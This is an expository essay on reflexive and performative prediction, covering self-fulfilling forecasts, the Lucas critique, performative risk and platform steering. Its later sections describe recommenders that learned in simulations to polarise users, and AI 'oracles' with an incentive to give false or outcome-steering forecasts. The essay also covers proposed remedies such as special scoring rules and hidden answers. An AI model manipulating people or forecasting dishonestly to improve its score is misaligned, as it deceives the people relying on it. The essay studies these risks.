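Suppose the magazine has 100 letters, none of which has any effect, and its model estimates each letter's effect with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 on average, but the magazine will get 0 when it sends that letter. With 10,000 such letters the highest estimate would be about 3.9, and with a million about 4.9, so searching more letters only widens the gap between the predicted and actual effect. The highest estimate is too high even though the model's estimates for letters picked at random would be right on average.

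Search still helps if the letters' true effects differ. If those effects also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate among 100 letters will be about 3.5, and that letter's true effect will be about 1.8. That is half of what the magazine expected but far better than a random letter. If the errors are three times as large as the real differences, the estimate will be about 7.9 and the true effect about 0.8.

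The trouble is worse when the model predicts the effects of some options more accurately than others. Suppose 50 letters are of a familiar kind, each with a true effect of 1 and a typical prediction error of 0.1, and another 50 are of an unfamiliar kind, each with no effect and a typical error of 1. The best familiar letter will have an estimated effect of about 1.2, and the best unfamiliar one about 2.2. The magazine will almost always choose an unfamiliar letter and gain nothing, when any familiar letter would have had an effect of 1. *Distribution shift* is the machine-learning term for a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. Here the search itself causes the shift, by favouring options unlike those in the data.

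David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this happen in *World Models* (2018), when they trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting in the model but not in the real game. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model and about 190 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random. When they made the model more random, which made its flaws harder to exploit, the agent lasted about 900 steps in the model and about 1,100 in the real game.

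One remedy is to penalise uncertainty. If the magazine subtracts twice the standard deviation of the error from each estimate, the best familiar letter scores about 1.0 and the best strange one about 0.2, so the magazine will usually choose a familiar letter. But it would usually reject a strange letter whose true effect was 2.5, because that letter would score only about 0.5. The penalty also requires knowing how large the errors are. Developers often estimate this by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ, which fails if all the models make the same mistake.

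Another remedy is to consider only actions close to those in the data. This is a minor limitation if the magazine wants an ordinary response, such as a renewal, because its records contain many letters that led to one. It is a much greater limitation if someone wants people to do things they have hardly ever done, since there may be no record of a message that had that effect. Staying near the data therefore allows a good deal of steering but much less control in the full sense.

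The magazine could also test the most promising letters on real subscribers, add the results to its data and retrain the model. A new test exposes a useless letter because the test's errors are independent of the ones that made the letter look good. The magazine has to repeat the process because a search of the retrained model will tend to find its remaining mistakes. Each round takes time and uses up subscribers on letters that may put them off. If a person will make a decision only once, the magazine can't test its letters on that person first and has to rely on tests on other people, who may respond differently.

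## What happens when people react to a prediction about themselves?

When people learn of a prediction about themselves, their reaction can make it come true or make it fail. Philosophers call such predictions *reflexive*. Because of these reactions, control can fail even with a correct causal model, a thorough search and quick feedback. The heated room and the chemical tank don't have this problem, because forecasting a temperature doesn't change it.

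### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publish a correct forecast of the economy. His reason, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, was that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. If a respected institute announces that wheat will be expensive next year, farmers may sow more of it and bring the price down. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's escape from Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel to the end of the line, Holmes should get off earlier. But if Moriarty expects that too, Holmes should stay on, and so on without end.

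Forecasts can also make themselves come true. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses within days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first and leads to behaviour that makes it true. A "suicidal prophecy" leads to behaviour that makes it fail. Merton thought such effects were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, pointed out that a prediction of a comet's return might provoke someone to intercept and destroy it. In his view, the social sciences differ only in that the people a prediction describes are often the ones who falsify it.

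A self-fulfilling forecast can make a forecaster look wiser than they are. Whoever started the rumour about Merton's bank could cite the collapse as proof that the rumour was true. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, examines how such forecasts distort the evidence for the beliefs behind them. Suppose three voters, A, B and C, each flip a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst who believes that A will vote for X predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 if the belief is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X is three times as likely if the analyst is right about A. Now suppose the analyst announces the prediction, and B votes for X as a result. The probabilities become 1 and 1/2, so a win for X is weaker evidence for the belief, being only twice as likely if the analyst is right.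 Kopec shows that in other cases a fulfilled forecast can be no evidence for the theory behind it, or even evidence against it. A good record of published forecasts may therefore overstate how well a forecaster understands people.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Morgenstern was right that publishing a forecast can change the outcome, but the forecast might still be correct if the forecaster allows for the change in advance. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections, proved that under fairly mild conditions there is at least one forecast that will come true if published.

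Let p be the published forecast of the share of a town's voters who will support a new tram line, and let R(p) be the share who actually support it after hearing the forecast. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Suppose R is *continuous*, meaning that its graph has no jumps, and consider the difference

g(p) = R(p) − p

The difference g(p) = R(p) − p equals R(0) at p = 0, which can't be below 0, and R(1) − 1 at p = 1, which can't be above 0. Because g doesn't jump as p goes from 0 to 1, it must equal 0 somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the same proof by pointing out that anyone who draws a line from the left side of a square to the right side, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, has to touch the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses a more general result, Brouwer's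 fixed-point theorem.

For example, let R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so that each extra percentage point in the published forecast raises support by half a point, and suppose 50 per cent would support the line if nobody published a forecast. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 50 per cent, it will be wrong, because 55 per cent will then support the line. A published forecast of 60 per cent will be right, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, but the same forecast would be wrong if the pollster kept it secret, because support would stay at 50 per cent.

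If the town held many similar votes, this pollster could find the right figure by publishing each result as the next forecast. The forecasts would be 50, 55, 57.5 and so on, with the error halving each time. This method doesn't always work. Suppose drivers choose between a bridge and a tunnel and tend to avoid whichever is forecast to be busier, so that the share who take the bridge is R(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 50 per cent comes true. But if the forecaster starts with 40 per cent, 60 per cent take the bridge. Publishing 60 then produces 40, and the forecasts keep alternating without getting closer to 50.

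If R has a jump, there may be no correct forecast at all. Suppose 55 per cent of voters favour a candidate, but some of them only want to show support and will switch if they hear that the candidate is going to win:

R(p) = 0.55 if p is 0.5 or less

R(p) = 0.45 if p is more than 0.5

A forecast of victory or defeat then produces the opposite result. Scriven raised this kind of case against Simon, and found a jump at 50 per cent plausible because the predicted winner changes there. The outcome also depends on how many people switch. If only 2 per cent of voters switch, the candidate still gets 53 per cent after a forecast of victory, so the pollster can correctly publish 53.

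Real electorates probably shift less abruptly, because people differ in how close a race must look before they react. If the result falls evenly from 55 to 45 per cent as the forecast rises from 48 to 52, R is continuous again, and a forecast of exactly 50 comes true. But if a pollster publishes 51, the result will be 47.5, so even a small mistake about R leads to a larger error in the forecast.

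### Objections to the theorem

The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to a newspaper that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete things such as choices. Votes come in whole numbers, so R can only move in steps. This is a good objection to the claim that an exactly correct forecast must exist, but an approximate version of the claim still holds if the steps are small. Suppose that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than nine votes. The difference between result and forecast then changes by at most ten with each added vote. Since the difference starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below, some forecast must be right to within five votes.

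Other critics have denied that pure mathematics can establish facts about society, even about what is possible. They add that nobody needs the proof, because everyone knows that published election forecasts sometimes come true. Only observation can show whether a real population has a continuous R, but the theorem does show that Morgenstern's conclusion, that correct public forecasts are impossible, doesn't follow from his premise.

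A more practical difficulty is that the forecaster has to know R. This includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In the tram example, suppose voters believe the pollster only enough to move the result halfway from 50 per cent to R(p). A pollster who expects voters to believe the forecast fully will publish 60 per cent, but the result will be 55. The correct forecast would have been about 53. Palacio-Vera also reports a 1964 study by the economist Kurt Rothschild of farm prices that rise and fall in cycles. With perfect public forecasts the swings died away, but with imperfect ones the price never settled.

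Some voters react to election polls by moving towards the leading party (the *bandwagon effect*), and others by moving towards the trailing one (the *underdog effect*). In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the first to mental shortcuts and the second to concerns about fairness, and note that published studies differ on how strong each effect is.

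The effect of a public forecast also depends on whether people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera uses *hermits* for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and *trackers* for people who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a model where people revise their expectations after each error, Palacio-Vera finds that if a group has many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. At a bank whose depositors are all trackers, either "nobody will withdraw" or "everybody will withdraw" can come true, so a trusted forecaster steers the depositors by choosing which one to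 announce.

The theorem is also less reassuring for a whole economy than for a single market or election. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies a model of general exchange under uncertainty. In that model, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### The person who does the opposite

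A large crowd's response may vary almost continuously with the forecast, but the response of one person with a yes-or-no choice can't. A subscriber determined to prove the magazine wrong will cancel if told "you will renew" and renew if told "you will cancel". Scriven argued that such a person can defeat a prediction even if nobody announces it.

His argument concerns a predictor and an avoider, who wants above all to make the prediction false. The avoider has the same information as the predictor and can work out what it implies before having to choose. Suppose the information implies that the avoider will turn left. The avoider works this out and turns right, so the prediction is false. The same would happen with any other prediction, so true information can't imply what the avoider will choose.

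Reversing the prediction at the last moment doesn't help the predictor, because the avoider can work out the reversal too. Predicting percentages doesn't help either, because if the predictor concludes that the avoider will turn left 70 per cent of the time, the avoider can do so 30 per cent of the time. Scriven notes that one could easily program a computer to behave this way, so the avoider doesn't need a mysterious kind of free will. Alan Turing had used a similar argument in 1936 to prove that some questions about what a computer program will do have no general method of solution. Scriven concluded that nobody can predict all choices, even if causes determine every one, though someone could still explain them afterwards.

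Scriven proposed an experiment to show that he could defy even a prediction based on complete knowledge of him. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. An omniscient predictor would also have had to choose left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching the omniscient prediction. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched, and so that he never defied the omniscient prediction, is about one in a thousand.

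Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, identified a hidden premise in the main argument. The predictor's failure is significant only if the predictor had enough time and computing power to finish the prediction, and the avoider must have enough to finish copying the predictor's calculation. But each has to work out what the other will calculate.

Suppose that working through someone else's calculation always takes at least one more step than the calculation itself. The predictor and the avoider then can't both finish working through each other's calculations, because each would need to take more steps than the other. If the predictor finishes, the avoider doesn't learn the prediction in time, so it comes true. Otherwise, the predictor can only guess.

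Lewis and Richardson accept that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict the avoider's choice, and that for any predictor there could be an avoider with enough to escape prediction. They deny it follows that a predictor and an avoider could both have enough against each other. They also say that an avoider who could put off the choice for as long as the calculation takes would escape prediction. But if the predictor were equally patient, neither would ever stop, and Lewis and Richardson don't grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

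Their reply seems right, but it applies only to an avoider who has to work out the prediction. In that case, the outcome depends on who can calculate more, which would normally favour a company with a large computer over a subscriber. Someone who hears the prediction, or finds it in a leaked file, can do the opposite without calculating anything.

### Acting on a secret forecast

A forecaster can avoid the paradox by keeping the forecast secret, as Skinner advised in the case of a friend who is going to buy a car. The friend then has no prediction to contradict, unless he can work it out himself. But a controller has to act on the forecast, which may reveal it. In Scriven's example, an insurer refuses to cover a driver because of a bad record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident and may drive more carefully, which would make the prediction false. Scriven adds that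 a side in a war with secret information about what the enemy will do should save it for a very large gain, because using it sacrifices later success.

People can also react to an action based on a prediction without knowing about the prediction. Merton describes white American trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed that Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of these workers, shut out of other jobs, then accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the belief. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. The workers would have responded to their exclusion even if the unionists had never stated their belief in public. Keeping a prediction secret prevents people from reacting to the prediction itself, but not to actions based on it. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability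 and Reflexivity*, sees a fundamental difference between reacting to a public prediction and reacting to discrimination based on a private one.

### When people foresee the controller

People have more time to adjust if the controller's action is a lasting policy. Suppose a subscription to the magazine costs £50, and 100 subscribers hesitate each year when theirs runs out. Fifty of them renew at full price, and a randomised trial shows that a £10 discount would raise this to 80. The 30 extra renewals at £40 each would bring in £1,200, and the discounts for the other 50 would cost £500, a gain of £700. So the magazine makes the offer permanent. The next year, another 300 subscribers who would have renewed at full price wait for the discount. Their discounts cost a further £3,000, so the offer now loses £2,300. The trial correctly measured the effect of a discount that subscribers didn't expect,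 but the magazine used the result to predict what would happen once they expected it.

The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic policy models in 1976. Economists were estimating relations from past data and using them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that those relations depend on people's expectations, and that a new policy changes the expectations. The standard example concerns inflation and unemployment. When prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. Suppose that, in per cent,

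unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people have long expected 2 per cent inflation, the records will show unemployment falling by half a point for each extra point of inflation. A government that relies on this might aim for 6 per cent inflation to reduce unemployment from 5 per cent to 3. At first it will succeed. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment will return to 5 per cent, and the country will still have the higher inflation.

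This problem differs from confounding. Even if inflation had varied at random around 2 per cent, the records would have shown the same relation, because expectations stayed the same throughout. Lucas wanted economists to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as tastes and technology, and work out how expectations would respond. One way to do this is to assume *rational expectations*, an idea John Muth introduced in 1961, in which people's expectations match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Such expectations are right on average when everyone acts on them, much like the forecasts Grunberg and Modigliani were looking for.

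Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that optimal control, choosing the best available action at each moment, can fail even when the controller has a correct model of people's expectations. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain and announces that it won't build dams there. But once there are houses on the plain, building dams to protect them is the best thing to do. People foresee this and build the houses. The government may have predicted all of this correctly and chosen the best action at each step, yet it ends up with the houses and the cost of the dams.

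The inflation example works in the same way. Suppose the government wants to make the following total as small as possible:

inflation² + 8 × unemployment

Workers and firms form their expectations first, and then the government chooses inflation. Each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, which reduces the second term by 4. So whatever people expect, the government's best choice is 2 per cent, which minimises inflation² − 4 × inflation. People can work this out, so they expect 2 per cent. Unemployment stays at 5, and the total is 4 + 40 = 44.

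If inflation were zero and everyone expected that, the total would be only 40. But if people believed a promise of zero inflation, the government could then choose 2 per cent instead, which would reduce unemployment to 4 and the total to 36. People foresee this temptation, so they don't believe the promise.

Optimal control works for the heated room because the room's temperature depends only on what has already happened, but what people do today also depends on what they expect the controller to do tomorrow. By tomorrow, the controller can no longer influence what people did today, so it no longer has a reason to keep to the part of the plan that was meant to do that.

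A controller can keep this kind of control if it can commit to a plan. A law against dams would discourage building on the flood plain if people thought the government couldn't repeal it. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one. A rule can still include feedback, as a thermostat's does, but it prevents the controller from improvising in situations the rule doesn't cover.

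Control can also work if people don't foresee what the controller will do. The government's 6 per cent inflation reduced unemployment while people still expected 2 per cent, and the magazine's discount was profitable in its first year. These gains disappear as people learn the policy, which they may do deliberately to resist it. A controller who deals with each person only once, or who changes methods faster than people can learn them, may keep the advantage much longer.

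## When does making a prediction become a way of steering?

A prediction becomes a way of steering when it affects what people do and the forecaster could have made a different one. Steering this way sometimes makes the forecaster more accurate.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

If a bank's depositors will each withdraw their money only when they expect the others to, a forecaster they trust can start a run by predicting one or prevent it by predicting that the bank will survive, and will be right either way. The forecaster has full control, but only over which of two outcomes happens. With twenty such banks, a forecaster could choose among about a million combinations of runs and survivals and still be right about every bank.

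How much choice an accurate forecaster has depends on how many forecasts would come true if published. The theorem that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved in 1954 guarantees at least one under mild conditions, and sometimes there is only one. In the tram example, where a published forecast of p led to support of 0.3 + 0.5p, only a forecast of 60 per cent would come true, so an accurate pollster had to publish that one. A pollster willing to be wrong could have produced any level of support from 30 to 80 per cent, but perhaps not for long. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2025) models people who decide whether to trust forecasts by how accurate past ones were. If real people do the same, steering with false forecasts reduces the trust it depends on, while choosing among accurate ones doesn't.

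A forecaster with no interest in the bank may still have a reason to prefer one outcome. Suppose 10 per cent of depositors withdraw their money after a forecast of calm and 95 per cent after a forecast of a run. The forecaster gives each depositor a probability of withdrawing and tries to minimise the average squared error. If that probability is q for every depositor and a share q withdraws, the error is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for the calm week and about 0.05 for the run. A forecaster who cared only about this score would cause the run by forecasting it, because depositors are easier to predict when nearly all of them do the same thing.

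Forecasts can also steer outcomes through the people who act on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient may die as a result. If another model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well. The first forecast then looks right in later records and the second looks wrong, so a hospital that judged its models by those records could keep the harmful model and drop the helpful one.

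### Models that change their own data

Machine learning researchers usually assume that people will behave the same way whichever model a company uses. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2020 and called the resulting framework *performative prediction*. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people would generate if that model were deployed. The function D, which they call the *distribution map*, therefore describes the effects of an intervention. Past records may not be enough to determine D, for the same reasons that they may not be enough to determine what a valve does.

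An example adapted from theirs shows how the framework works. Half of a magazine's subscribers are long-standing and half are new. The staff put more effort into subscribers whom the model expects to renew, so its forecasts partly fulfil themselves. The model gives long-standing subscribers a probability of 0.5 + θ of renewing and new ones 0.5 − θ. The real probabilities are

0.65 + 0.25θ for long-standing subscribers

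0.35 − 0.25θ for new subscribers

The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data it gives rise to:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The setting θ appears twice because it determines both the forecasts and, through the staff, what the subscribers do.

A model can now be the best in two ways. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that arise while it is in use. Here the stable model is θ = 0.2, which correctly predicts that 70 per cent of long-standing subscribers and 30 per cent of new ones will renew. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which here is θ = 0.3. It predicts 80 and 20 per cent, but the real figures are 72.5 and 27.5. Its average squared error is 0.205, compared with 0.21 for the stable model. Its exaggerated forecasts reduce the error by making subscribers easier to predict, partly because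 some new subscribers who would otherwise have renewed now leave.

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. Suppose the magazine starts by giving everyone a 50 per cent chance of renewing, and 65 per cent of long-standing subscribers renew. The retrained model predicts 65 per cent for them, which raises renewals to 68.75 per cent. Retraining again raises renewals to about 69.7 per cent. Each round reduces the gap from the stable figure of 70 per cent to a quarter of its previous size.

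Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved when retraining settles down like this. Their condition involves three numbers:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings.
- γ describes how sharply the error curves upwards as the settings move away from the best ones for given data.
- β describes how strongly a change in the data can change the slope of the error.

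If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most εβ/γ. In the magazine example, only the renewals can change, so γ and β are both 2 and ε must be less than 1, which it is, at 0.25. The drivers who avoided the bridge or the tunnel, depending on which was forecast to be busier, have a sensitivity ε of exactly 1, which is why those forecasts alternated forever between 40 and 60 per cent. If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

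The stable and optimal models are close together when people respond only weakly. When they respond strongly, a company can gain more by moving them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate that gain from ordinary learning by splitting the performative risk in two. If φ is the model in use now and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on present data, and they call reducing it "learning". The bracket is the change in error from deploying the new model, and reducing it is "steering". When the magazine replaces θ = 0.2 with θ = 0.3, the first term is 0.22, so the new model fits present subscribers worse than the old one. The bracket is −0.015, which more than offsets the worse fit.

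A model can therefore have a low error after deployment because it predicted people's existing behavior well or because it changed their behavior to match its predictions. An auditor with data from before deployment could distinguish the two by calculating the model's error on that data, provided nothing else had changed in the meantime.

### How far a forecaster can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company can change its users' behavior. For each action the company could take, such as changing its ranking algorithm, the measure averages how much each user's behavior would change. The company's *performative power* is the largest of these averages. They prove that this power limits how much accuracy a company can gain by steering its users, so a company with no performative power can improve its accuracy only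 by learning to predict them better.

This measures how far the company can move users, not whether it can control where they end up. A change that moved users far in random directions would count as a great deal of power.

Hardt and colleagues use a simple economic model to study what limits performative power. Someone who makes videos, for example, might adapt them to get a platform's recommendation. If the recommendation is worth £100 to them and they could earn £70 elsewhere, they will spend at most £30 on changing their videos. Better outside options therefore reduce the platform's power. Personalisation increases it, because the platform can ask each person for as much as that person will accept.

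If two platforms offer identical services and everyone goes to the less demanding one, the power of each falls to zero, but if the platforms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly. These results assume that people know the rules and can switch freely, so they probably overstate how well competition protects users from a platform that all their friends use. Users can also act together to change what a platform's model learns.

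Search engines are a real example, because they rank pages partly by predicting which ones people will want. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged some search results before they appeared. Over five months they collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent, and moving it down two places cut its share by more than half. On pages with shopping boxes, a lower place combined with boxes and adverts above it reduced the top result's clicks by about two thirds.

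Whichever result came first got the most clicks, so checking any of these rankings against the clicks would have roughly confirmed it. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there. Google's ranking therefore seems to succeed both by learning what people want and by steering them.

The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the sample may not be typical. But the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain when it investigated Google for favouring its own shopping service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner calculate that, with an effect of this size, Google could redirect about 30 per cent of a rival shopping site's traffic if 80 per cent of the site's visitors come from Google and 70 per cent of those come while the site is among the top two results.

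That is a lot of steering, but clicking on the first result takes almost no effort, and people may do it because the first result is usually good. The power to steer them depends on keeping it good. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's case had to stop after a week because users were too sensitive to the drop in quality.

### Accurate forecasts that are no use

An accurate forecast has to allow for how people will respond to it, which the forecaster may not know in advance. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can be accurate without this knowledge by making many forecasts and seeing what happens after each. This holds even if a small change in the forecast can make people's response jump, which the 1954 theorem did not allow.

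The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the outcome. Statisticians already had methods that keep forecasts right on average against any such opponent, by correcting each new forecast for past errors in similar cases. These methods also work when people merely react to a forecast rather than try to make it fail. To forecast a new case, Perdomo's procedure randomly picks one of the rules it used in earlier rounds. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and the procedure doesn't help anyone forecasting a single election.

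"Accurate" here means *calibrated*: about 70 per cent of the events forecast at 70 per cent happen, both overall and within each of many groups. Perdomo shows that forecasts can meet this standard and still be useless. Suppose an event's real probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right. But if a forecaster switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly above it, the event happens 51 per cent of the time after the first forecast and 49 per cent after the second, which averages 50. Only a test that distinguishes between the two forecasts would detect the error.

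These forecasts give no indication of which events will happen, and their average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this example. If the forecaster says 0 per cent instead, the event happens 1 per cent of the time, and if the forecaster says 100 per cent, it happens 99 per cent of the time. The average squared error is 0.01 in both cases.

Perdomo concludes that good predictors have to steer outcomes as well as match them. That follows if the aim is low error, but a self-fulfilling forecast that a student won't graduate scores exactly as well as a self-fulfilling forecast that the student will. The student would surely prefer an even chance of graduating to a confident forecast that makes them fail. To choose between the two forecasts, someone has to decide which outcome is better, because accuracy doesn't measure that.

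Steering a system also makes it harder to learn about that system. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a model that its developers train on a sample of people and then use on a whole population, when both may react to it. In the worst case, people in the sample react in ways that make the model's forecasts come true, while the population reacts in ways that make them wrong. For example, drivers in a trial might follow a navigation app's advice, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The developers would see excellent results in the trial and discover the problem only after releasing the app.

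Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on its sample, and these guarantees weaken as more people in the sample react to the model. In the German employment records they use as an illustration, 1,816 of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs had a change in their records within two weeks. If those changes were reactions to a model, the guarantee would be, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's error is at most 0.30 higher on the population than on the sample. Of that 0.30, 0.01 comes from ordinary sampling uncertainty and 0.29 from the 3 per cent of people whose records changed. For comparison, guessing 50 per cent for everyone gives an error of about 0.69 on the same scale.

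A weak guarantee doesn't prove that the model will do badly, and the records don't include any real predictions. But it still seems sensible for developers to keep the model they trained before anyone had reacted, and to use later rounds to estimate how many people react. The operator of the chemical tank faced a similar conflict, because good control of the temperature hid the effect of the valve.

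### Making people more predictable

If steering can reduce a model's error, a company that profits from accurate predictions might try to make its users more predictable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this claim about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). An algorithm that selects content to maximise clicks can show people what they like, but it can also change what they like until their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests this may push people towards extreme political views, because people with such views click more predictably.

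Galit Shmueli and Ali Tafti argued in 2020 that platforms can improve their apparent accuracy by pushing users towards the behaviour they have predicted. If a user has a 60 per cent chance of watching a video, even the best forecast has an average squared error of 0.24. If notifications raise the chance to 90 per cent, the error falls to 0.09. Hiding the video to reduce the chance to 10 per cent would lower the error by the same amount. Shmueli and Tafti warn that customers who buy such predictions may be disappointed. An insurer might pay for an accurate forecast of how people drive, and find that it fails once the platform stops influencing the drivers.

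Whether an algorithm learns to steer people depends on how its developers train it. Training on past records rewards a model only for matching how people already behaved. The incentive to change people appears when developers reward an algorithm for what users do over weeks or months, as some do with reinforcement learning. It can also appear without such rewards if a company tests several models on real users and keeps the one with the best results. Hardt and colleagues count such tests as a way of minimising performative risk, so a company could end up with a model that steers people even if nobody there intended it.

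Simulations support this account. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021) trained an algorithm to recommend political content to simulated users. It learned to polarise them with early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably. David Krueger and colleagues (2020) found that even a system with short-term goals can start to change its own future data when an outer layer of training selects among learning algorithms by their results over time. Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues (2022) also found manipulative recommendations in simulations. The team could avoid such recommendations by keeping users' preferences close to those that would develop under recommendations considered safe, and the recommender still held users' attention.

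But the researchers built these simulated users so that recommendations would change their preferences. The results show that learning algorithms can find this strategy where it exists, but not how well it works on real people.

Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change how much hostile political content people saw on X. After about ten days, their feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

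Feeds can therefore change how long people stay and, at least slightly, how they feel. Neither experiment tested whether the platform's algorithm makes people easier to predict. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to different feeds for several months, then comparing how well one model predicts their choices in a setting the platform doesn't control. No published study of a large platform seems to have done this, so Russell's claim remains plausible but unproven.

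### AI that only predicts

Some researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems that only answer questions, often called *oracles*, in the hope that they would be safer than systems that act. If people act on an oracle's answers, it faces the same choice as the bank's forecaster. It could say either yes or no when asked whether a bank will fail, and be right either way. An oracle that had learned to make its answers as accurate as possible might give whichever answer makes the world more predictable.

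An oracle might have an incentive to publish a false forecast. Suppose it forecasts a probability p that a council will approve a tram line, and publishing the forecast makes the real probability 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 60 per cent matches the real probability and has an average squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100 per cent is false, because it makes the real probability only 80 per cent, but its average squared error is 0.20. An oracle that minimises squared error will therefore forecast 100 per cent.

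Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means honest forecasts get the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect outcomes. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that do affect outcomes in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They proved that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has only limited influence, it is possible to design a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to a forecast that comes true. For questions with three or more possible answers, this is impossible in general.

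One rule that works for the tram line gives the oracle a score of

e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if the council approves the line

e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it doesn't

where K is a large number. With K = 100 the best forecast is 61 per cent, which makes the real probability 60.5. The rule's scores vary so enormously that it would be awkward to use in training, and it also doesn't settle which of several true forecasts the oracle should make. Among forecasts that come true, it rewards higher ones more, so at the bank it would favour announcing a run. Applying the same rule to the probability that there won't be a run would favour announcing calm. Whoever chose the rule would have chosen the outcome.

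Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested in 2017 that developers could remove the incentive to steer by hiding some answers. On a few random occasions, nobody sees the oracle's answer until the outcome is known, and only those answers count towards its score. The oracle then scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is a passive forecast, and starting a bank run would not improve its score. However, its answers may be wrong when people do read them. In the earlier example of a poll on the tram line, it would predict 50 per cent support, and publishing that prediction would raise support to 55 per cent.

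Another idea is to make the predictors compete. Rubi Hudson (2024) considers a person who asks AI advisers what each possible decision would lead to before deciding. A single adviser scored on accuracy has an incentive to push the person towards the most predictable option. Hudson shows that this incentive disappears if several advisers compete and each can gain only what the others lose, because making the world more predictable helps them all equally.

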